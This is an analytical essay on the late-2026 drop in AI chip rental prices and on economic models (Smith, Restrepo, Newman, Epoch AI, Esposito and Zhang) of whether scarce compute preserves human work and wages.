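The chip rental market weakened in the second half of November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks, according to a summary of its reporting in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026).

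SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Small customers had been paying extra because chips were scarce, and the cut brought their price down to about what Anthropic and Google paid. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at around $5 an hour per chip, 23% below the market rent at the time.

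Many outlets carried this news, including 自由時報 in *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), but all relied on one SemiAnalysis report. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, confirmed the price cut and disputed the rest. He said Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more capacity, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Earlier in the month, Anthropic executives had told analysts that the agreement would not continue past mid-2027.

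There were other signs of spare capacity. Featherless AI, a company that runs open models, signed leases of three to five years for B200s and B300s at rents 20% below October's average. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to but no longer needed.

Musk said that rents were falling only for lots of fewer than about 5,000 chips, while rents for large training clusters were still rising, sometimes considerably. This is plausible because the chips in a training cluster need fast connections between them, so a customer can't assemble one from chips that ten startups have left over. But Musk is selling this capacity, and the 50,000 H200s on offer below the market rent don't fit his account well, unless customers no longer want H200s for training.

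Hourly rents fell much less than contract rents. The B200's rent fell 8.8% between its peak on 8 November and 24 November, by Ornn's figures, and in early December it was still 40% higher than three months earlier. Only the B300's rent fell sharply, by 24% from mid-October. Ornn's head of markets called the decline a one-time dip, and Silicon Data's head of research had seen no evidence of weaker demand.

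The rent in a multi-year contract depends on what both sides expect rents to be in 2028 or 2029, while an hourly rent depends on how many chips are free today. Contract rents fell more than hourly rents, which suggests that the shortage traders expect in the future shrank more than the present one.

### Why rents fell

财联社 lists three proposed causes: export controls, higher financing costs and a shortage of data centres.

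Export controls are the strongest explanation, because the timing fits. New American rules stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres in Southeast Asia, and suppliers began redirecting chips to the United States. The head of General Compute, a neocloud, guessed that about a gigawatt of capacity might come back to the market. At roughly a million H100e per gigawatt, that is about 2% of the stock expected at the end of 2026, but it could still have a large effect on the much smaller market for chips available to rent.

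If rents fell mainly because of export controls, we can't tell from the drop whether the world has enough compute. American customers got chips that Chinese companies lost. Z.AI, one of those companies, may delay the release of its GLM-5.5 model from November to 2027, according to EconoTimes.

Higher financing costs can push rents in either direction. A startup that can't borrow can't commit to a five-year lease, which lowers contract rents. But a company that can't borrow to buy chips may rent them instead, which raises rents, and some analysts blamed tight credit for the earlier rise in H100 rents. The direct effect of interest is too small to explain that rise, since each extra percentage point adds only about 3 cents an hour to the cost of an H100, while its rent went up by about a dollar. If tight credit was responsible, it must have raised rents by keeping companies from buying chips.

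A shortage of data centres explains less. Companies with nowhere to put new chips have a reason to order fewer, but the shortage should make chips that are already running more valuable. It could lower the rent on a contract only if the customer had to find space in a data centre for the chips.

Traders may also have been anticipating new supply. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. SpaceX alone plans to expand from about 3 gigawatts to 13 by the end of 2027. Since most of its leases are short, it has good reason to find customers for its older chips before the new ones arrive.

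Falling rents can also reduce future supply. Neoclouds borrow against their chips, so when rents drop, they can borrow less and buy fewer new chips. Lenders were already pulling back in November, when CoreWeave's bonds fell to record lows. Nvidia has partly offset this by promising to buy up to $32 billion of computing capacity from certain neoclouds if they can't earn enough from it. Without such support, a brief surplus could lead to another shortage a year or two later.

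### Rents and the long run

Chip rent is the price of time on a chip, and better algorithms let the same chip do more work each year. If an H100's rent rises 60% while the work it can do in an hour triples, the compute for each task costs 47% less. Rents can therefore rise for years while AI labour gets cheaper and more plentiful. Rents for older chips can also fall because newer chips are more attractive, even if more compute would still allow much more AI work.

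Long contracts are a better guide to the future than hourly rents because both parties have to bet on how it will turn out. Jensen Huang said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion and can bring in $40 billion a year. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), only the shortest contracts pay that much.

| Length of contract | Yearly rent per megawatt |
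|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | about $40 million |
| 3 years | over $20 million |
| 5 years | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |

Building the capacity costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year per megawatt, spread over five years. So the cheapest five-year contracts barely cover construction, while the shortest contracts pay about four times as much.

The five-year contracts in the table pay between 24% and 47% of the short-term rent. A chip's rent should fall over five years even if the shortage lasts, because better chips reach the market. If the rent dropped by a third each year, in line with the price of computation, the five-year average would be about 43% of the starting rent. Ageing alone would therefore explain the contracts at the top of the range, and only the lower-paying ones suggest that investors expect scarcity to ease. Chip owners will also accept less from a customer who commits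 for five years, which could account for part of the discount.

Ornn's own estimates of contract prices give a similar picture. In August, it put the rent on a three-year B200 contract at 69.1% of the one-month rent and on a five-year contract at 53.8%. Those two figures imply a rent for the fourth and fifth years:

> 5 × 0.538 = 3 × 0.691 + 2 × rent in years 4 and 5
>
> rent in years 4 and 5 ≈ 0.31

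Ageing alone would bring it down to about 21%. Before the November fall, Ornn's analysts seem to have expected B200s to hold their value better than the trend in hardware would suggest, and didn't expect a glut. These are analysts' estimates, not prices anyone has agreed to trade at.

Such expectations have been wrong before. Silicon Data's head of research says rents rose faster over the past year than forward prices had implied, and he expects this to continue. Dell's chief operating officer expects demand to exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts rents of hundreds of dollars an hour as AI begins to improve itself. But Goldman Sachs' head of Delta-One trading thinks oversupply is the largest medium-term risk. Most of these people have something to sell or a position to defend. Large bets on AI wiped out Aschenbrenner's fund in the summer,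 and he has since taken a large stake in Anthropic.

An older forecast shows how hard it is to predict a shortage from total supply and demand. Around 2024, BCG Henderson Institute, the consulting firm BCG's think tank, argued that a lasting scarcity of computing power was unlikely. Even with moderate growth in supply and what it considered bullish growth in demand, its model projected that generative AI would need only about 34% of the world's data-centre AI computing supply by 2028.

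Demand seems to have passed that level years early, before the shortage of 2026. The five best-resourced AI developers alone probably had 38% to 51% of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025, and most of their work is generative AI.

A share well below 100% did not rule out a shortage, because the rest of the world's chips already had users. A developer that needed more in March 2026 had to outbid them or wait for a new data centre. The institute could still be right that scarcity won't last, since its forecast runs to 2028 and more supply is due by then.

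## Whether scarce compute leaves work and wages for people

A shortage of chips makes AI labour expensive, and expensive AI may leave more work for people. In the best-known version of this argument, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, many similar to today's, even if AI becomes better than people at every task. In his 2026 repost, Smith stressed that this is a possibility, and that it depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people.

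He claims that people will have work and that the work will pay well. The first claim holds up much better than the second.

### Who does the work

Smith relies on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by spending time on it. In a textbook example Smith borrows, a venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but still employs one, because he would lose an hour of making deals for every hour he spent typing. The secretary has the comparative advantage in typing despite being worse at everything. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even if they are bad at it.

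Compute limits AI in the same way that time limits the venture capitalist. People can work without compute, but AI can't, and the world has a finite amount of it at any moment, so using it for one AI task means not using it for another.

Smith imagines a unit of compute that can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. The AI produces five times as much value as the human doctor, but using it for medicine gives up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine.

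The right choice also depends on what the human doctor would do otherwise. If her next-best work is worth h, the two options are:

> human sees the patient: $200 + value of the compute elsewhere
>
> AI sees the patient: $1,000 + h

The human should keep the appointment only while compute is worth more elsewhere than $800 plus the value of her next-best work. If that work is worth $50, the threshold is $850, and using the compute for engineering, at $2,000, is well above it.

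But the $2,000 has to be the value of the next unit of compute, not just of the unit put to the most valuable use. Suppose there are ten units and only four units' worth of engineering to do. The other six go to the next most valuable use. If that is worth $600, the AI should see the patient. Smith's argument therefore depends on both finite compute and plenty of uses worth more than $850.

Critics told Smith that compute would get so cheap that comparative advantage would stop mattering. He answered that no amount of physical abundance can make it irrelevant, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and so the opportunity cost of using AI for lesser tasks keeps rising.

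The claim that scarce compute leaves work and wages for people is partly true by definition, because people have a comparative advantage somewhere as long as using AI in one place means not using it in another. The rest is a prediction that valuable uses of compute will grow at least as fast as the supply of compute. That prediction may be wrong. American companies' spending on tokens barely grew for a few months in 2026 even as prices fell.

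### What the work pays

Smith expects human work to pay well because customers will be rich. He writes that if AI raised incomes to $10 million a person, people would happily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. But they would pay a human doctor $2,000 only if an AI doctor cost at least as much.

One-fifth of a unit of compute produces $200 of medicine, the same as the human doctor's hour. If patients don't care who treats them, they won't pay her more than that fifth of a unit costs:

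> wage ≤ price of a unit of compute ÷ 5

When a unit of compute costs $2,000, the ceiling on the doctor's pay for the appointment is $400. The appointment is worth only $200 to the patient, so AI doesn't reduce the doctor's pay. When a unit costs $500, the ceiling falls to $100, so she can earn at most half as much as before, even though she is just as good a doctor.

This assumes that patients can buy AI medicine in small amounts. If the $1,000 is instead the value of one much better appointment, a patient can't buy a fifth of it. An AI appointment priced at $500 leaves the patient $500 better off, while a free appointment with the human leaves the patient only $200 better off, so the human loses the patient whatever she charges.

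| Price of a unit of compute | Most she can earn if AI work is divisible | Most she can earn if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | nothing |

She can look for other work, but the same kind of ceiling applies to anything else AI can do.

Actual token prices suggest a low ceiling on software engineers' wages if AI could do their whole job. Epoch AI put an hour of software work at $1 to $10 in tokens, so tokens would have to cost between 5 and 100 times as much to leave room for wages of $50 to $100 an hour. Engineers still earn those wages because AI can't yet do everything they do or because employers haven't worked out how to use it, not because compute is scarce.

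### Horses, land and energy

The technology blogger Steve Newman (2024) thinks the argument fails in a world full of very capable AI. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, he points out that nobody will want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon has a higher success rate. He adds that explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it, and that the work left to people may change faster than they can retrain. Smith shares this last worry.

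A reader replied to Newman that human work would be worse but much cheaper, since AI would be busy with work such as fusion research. This partly answers Newman. If explaining the job and checking the result takes $30 of somebody's time, the threshold in Smith's example rises from $800 + h to $830 + h, which could still be exceeded if compute is scarce enough.

Newman's point about inputs is harder to answer. Most jobs use valuable inputs, and AI may get more out of them. Comparative advantage leads to a job only if a person's work is worth more than the inputs it uses up. Suppose a van driver delivers $40 worth of parcels an hour but causes accidents that cost $45 an hour on average. No company should employ him at any wage, however expensive compute is.

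This also happened to horses, an example Smith raises himself. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their numbers collapsed once motor vehicles arrived. Feed had become cheaper, but city land for stables and human time to look after the horses had become scarce. Horses could still do useful work, but it was worth less than their upkeep.

People need land and energy too. If AI became valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or even food. Smith gives a milder present-day example, in which farms take most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leave nearby households short.

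He thinks AI may not get that far, because making compute takes much more than energy. He cites Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so something else must be making factories more expensive, and people don't compete with AI for it. This is weak evidence that compute will stay scarce, because the law describes the cost of one factory, and each new generation of factories makes far more computing power. The cost of a factory grows by about 19% a year, while the price of computation has kept falling by roughly a third a year.

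In emails to Smith in *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman asks why anyone who cared only about wealth would stop at a fixed amount of compute. They could turn farmland into solar farms and use building materials for robots instead of houses. Employing people also has an opportunity cost, namely the chip factories that the same resources could have built.

Smith answered that this depends on technology, and that governments could prevent it with one rule limiting data centres' electricity use. They could also nationalise natural resources and share out the proceeds, as Alaska does with its Permanent Fund. The two men ended up agreeing on a lot. People will have plenty of work if nature or the law limits how much AI anyone can build. Without such a limit, they may need a share of the wealth instead. If there is neither a limit nor a share, and AI replaces every human skill, many people could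 become very poor.

Newman doesn't expect a natural limit. If he is right, comparative advantage no longer guarantees jobs, and they depend on government policy. Smith has moved some way towards this view. In 2026 he called for laws to keep data centres from taking too much land and energy, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

Land can also become more expensive without AI using any of it. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with automated goods, land and everything else. Suppose the economy has 100 units of resources and uses 40 to make automated goods, leaving 60 for other consumption. If people spend as much on land as on that other consumption, land rents are 60. If automation then gets cheaper and 20 units are enough to meet demand for automated goods, 80 are left for other consumption and land rents rise to 80.

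The opposite happens if people buy so many more automated goods that they spend more on them in total. So a worker's pay might, but need not, buy far more software and less housing. Much depends on who owns the land, since landowners receive the rents as income.

### When AI can do every job

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has worked out what happens to wages if AI can do everything and compute keeps growing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from a simple equation for each type of work, ω:

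> work done = human labour + compute ÷ α(ω)

Here α is the compute needed to match one unit of a given type of human work. If α is 10, 50 units of compute do as much as 5 units of human work. If α is infinite, AI can't do that type of work. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge that makes α finite for every type of work, including physical and social work. He also assumes that doubling the amount of every type of work doubles output.

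Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that output can grow without limit only if the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also does. Restrepo's possible examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning that output can keep growing while both the amount of that work and the value of an extra unit stay bounded. He suggests that hospitality, crafts, customer support and academic economics might belong here.

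Restrepo proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. If people alone did some of this work, the amount done would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew. The work would become increasingly valuable until it was worth moving compute into it.

This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which suggests that AI should make the bread and people the wine. Restrepo, in the slides *We Wont Be Missed*, asks what good a world is with abundant bread and no wine. But in trade theory, a large enough country makes both goods and its costs set both prices, and AI plays the role of that country here.

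An example shows what this does to wages. Suppose an economy needs research and care. Compute does the research, people have 100 hours available for care, and 10 units of compute can match an hour of either. Output depends on both:

> output = √(hours of research × hours of care)

| Compute | Output | Wage per hour | Labour's share of income | Wage if AI can't do care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
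| 1,000 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 550 | 0.50 | 9% | 1.58 |
| 100,000 | 5,050 | 0.50 | 1% | 5.00 |

With fewer than 1,000 units of compute, each unit is worth more in research than in care, and wages rise as compute grows because more research makes each hour of care more valuable. At 1,000 units, an hour of care pays as much as 10 units of compute add to output in research. After that, some of the extra compute goes into care. Each new unit adds 0.05 to output, and an hour of human care saves 10 units, so that hour pays 0.50 however rich the economy gets.

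The same reasoning works for any number of tasks. Once compute does all the work, alone or alongside people, an hour of labour is equivalent to α units of compute. If A is the output from one more unit of compute, then:

> output = A × (compute + compute equivalent of all human labour)
>
> wage = A × α
>
> labour's share = compute equivalent of labour ÷ (compute + compute equivalent of labour)

People who can do several tasks choose the one with the highest α, where they save the most compute. Because the amount of human labour is fixed while compute keeps growing, labour's share of income tends to zero, but wages do not.

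Restrepo's result supports part of Smith's argument. The price of compute settles at A, which is above zero, so even unlimited growth in compute doesn't make human work worthless. But the price doesn't keep rising as Smith expects, and wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing.

Comparative advantage still affects how high wages settle. They settle higher when AI is much less efficient at people's work than at everything else. If AI becomes five times as efficient at both research and care in the example, the wage stays at 0.50, because each unit of compute is worth five times as much. The wage rises to 1.12 if AI improves fivefold only at research, and falls to 0.22 if it improves fivefold only at care.

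The ceiling on wages also applies to supplementary work. People may keep this work indefinitely, but only because they do it for less than the compute would cost. Restrepo thinks many of today's jobs could survive this way, with steady pay that never keeps up with economic growth.

Even if AI could do every job, labour's share would take years to collapse. With chips that could do the work of perhaps 290 million people at the end of 2025, the formula would give the world's 3.5 billion workers about 92% of the income that labour and compute earn together. If compute then tripled every year for five years, labour's share would fall below 5%.

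### Why total wages can still rise

Total wages can rise even as they shrink as a share of the economy, if the economy grows fast enough. Restrepo proves that total wages during and after the transition are at least as high as in an economy with no AI.

To see why, suppose a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before it. They would produce 1% of the old economy's total wages. The rest of the economy would lose what those workers add to output now, which in a competitive market equals 1% of today's total wages. If the old wages were higher than today's, the move would increase total output. But a competitive market already produces as much as it can, so the old wages can't have been higher.

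Another result in the paper is that adding compute never lowers total wages if AI's abilities stay the same. The extra compute lowers the price that existing compute earns, and workers receive the difference. Some workers can still lose, as Smith's doctor does when the price of compute falls to $500, while others gain because cheap compute makes their work more productive.

So in this model, a cap on data centres wouldn't raise total wages. In the example, an hour of care pays half as much with 250 units of compute as with 1,000. Smith's case for limiting data centres has to depend on land and energy, which the model leaves out.

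Scarce compute makes the transition more gradual for workers. If AI can do a job but compute is too expensive, employers automate it only when the cost of compute falls to the wage, and workers move gradually to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and employers are waiting for better algorithms, they automate a job as soon as AI can do it. When AI takes over the last task a group of workers can do, their wages drop suddenly to the compute cost of replacing them. Smith mentions a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages also partially collapse at the end.

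Software work looks more like the sudden case. If expensive compute were holding back its automation, the tokens needed to do an hour of a person's work would cost about as much as that person's hourly wage. Epoch AI estimates that they cost far less.

### How secure those gains are

In their *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers will gain. They note that he compares full automation with no automation, while today's economy is already partly automated, so workers could end up worse off than they are now even if they are better off than in a world without AI. They also cite evidence that wages have fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

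They also object to treating labour and compute as the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would need land and materials, and might have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this and shows that the combined income of workers and the owners of other scarce resources still wouldn't fall, but that doesn't protect workers who own none of those resources.

Workers also may not be paid what their work adds to output, although the model assumes they are. The owners of AI could become powerful enough to change how income is divided. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns.

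Thompson and colleagues are less convincing about how slowly compute might grow. They show that the yearly improvement in microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48% to 8%, but those figures end in 2013 and don't cover AI chips, which have recently improved by 40% or more a year. They also cite a study of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if automation costs halved every year, but the cost of getting a given result from a language model has been falling much faster than that. Still, they are right that Restrepo assumes growth in compute instead of explaining it. If automating more work didn't pay for more chips, compute could stop growing well before wages reached their ceiling.

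They question whether compute can replace all human work at any price. People watch athletes, for example, because athletes are human. Restrepo replies in his slides that sports compete with AI-generated entertainment, and that even if people valued an art without limit, only a select few would earn growing wages from it. That seems right for sports stars, but it is less clear for nurses or teachers if enough people insist on a human.

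Physical work could matter more, since far more people do it. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) starts from the observation that tasks people find easy, such as handling objects, can take much more computation than mathematics. If AI can never do some essential physical work, labour can keep a constant share of income, as in the last column of the research and care table. Wages then grow with the economy.

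Bara also considers a case in which physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work. AI starts to take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92, assuming that compute grows by only 22% a year. If compute kept growing at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, AI would start to take over physical work after 19 years. Very high compute requirements therefore delay the fall in labour's share, but only work that AI cannot do at all prevents it permanently.

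### What determines the price of compute

Restrepo takes both compute and α as given, but developers lower α partly by using compute for training. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and economic growth, includes the choice of how to split compute between training and running models. In the simulation, training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and past a certain threshold, every tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks. The number of digital workers on those tasks is the compute left for running models divided by the compute each worker needs.

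Using more compute to run a model can partly make up for less training, so a task that calls for three times the best model's training compute might still be possible with nine times as much running compute per worker. A shortage can therefore protect human work in two ways, by leaving some tasks out of AI's reach and by making others too expensive. When developers move chips from serving customers to training, they leave more work for people this year but probably less in later years.

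Epoch AI doesn't list wages among the model's results. But the model adds human and digital workers together within each task, as Restrepo's equation does, so a similar ceiling on wages should apply to any task AI can do. The model also has a planner who maximises consumption for a typical household, so it doesn't address who owns the chips.

Whether compute keeps its value also depends on demand. Song compares two cases. In the first, people want a fixed amount of AI output while technology keeps making each chip more productive. Spending on that output shrinks towards zero, and chips' income falls with it, even if the number of chips stays the same. In the second, people want more output than chips can produce, so chip owners can charge a scarcity rent for as long as the shortage lasts. In Song's simulations, compute's income falls from 64 to almost nothing in the first case and rises from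 446 to 607 in the second.

These are made-up economies with no workers in them, and Song says a person still has to make a final check of the proofs. But the contrast follows from a few lines of algebra, and it matters for Smith's argument. The pay ceiling for work AI can do is α times the price of compute. If people eventually have all the AI output they want, that price can fall towards zero, and the ceiling falls with it. Restrepo avoids this outcome by assuming that people always want more output.

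Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, assume that the supply of compute rises with its price. In their main case, using twice as much compute doubles the price. The same increase raises the price 16-fold if suppliers respond much less, and by only 19% if they respond much more. A rush to automate can therefore make further automation too expensive.

Employers also pay people to review AI's work. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour at $40, and reviewing an AI's attempt takes 15 minutes and costs $10. The employer uses AI if the compute costs less than $30. Even with free compute, every task would need $10 of human work, so the price of compute does not cap wages.

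That assumption helps explain why their results are so much better for workers than Restrepo's. They simulate a 50% improvement in how efficiently AI uses compute, along with a fall in the effort needed to start new projects. After 15 years, real wages are 4.4% higher and people work slightly more paid hours. Consumption is 8.0% higher if compute supply responds strongly to price and 5.7% higher if it responds weakly, so in this model scarce compute leaves people poorer than they would be if supply could expand more easily.

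The transition can still hurt workers. If AI improves suddenly and existing businesses need years to expand their sales, paid hours initially fall 4.6% and wages 9.2%. Hours recover after about three years.

| Model | What it assumes | What follows for people |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Compute is limited, valuable uses keep growing, and AI doesn't take people's land and energy | They keep work that may pay well |
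| Restrepo | AI can do all work, compute grows without limit, and nothing else is scarce | Wages level off and labour's share tends to zero |
| Bara | AI can never do some essential physical work | Labour keeps a constant share |
| Epoch AI | Training determines which tasks AI can do | AI takes over more tasks, with no listed result for wages |
| Song | Demand is fixed, or chips can't meet it | No workers in the model, but compute's income vanishes or lasts |
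| Esposito and Zhang | People review AI's work, and compute costs more as demand grows | Wages rise modestly, perhaps after a fall |

Employment data can't yet show which of these is closest. Esposito and Zhang find that up to early 2026, American industries more exposed to language models had not clearly lost more jobs than others. But if AI's gains spread over seven years, as they think likely, their model predicts that paid hours will fall by only 0.23% at the lowest point. That is too small to see in payroll figures, so the data fit a small effect and no effect equally well.
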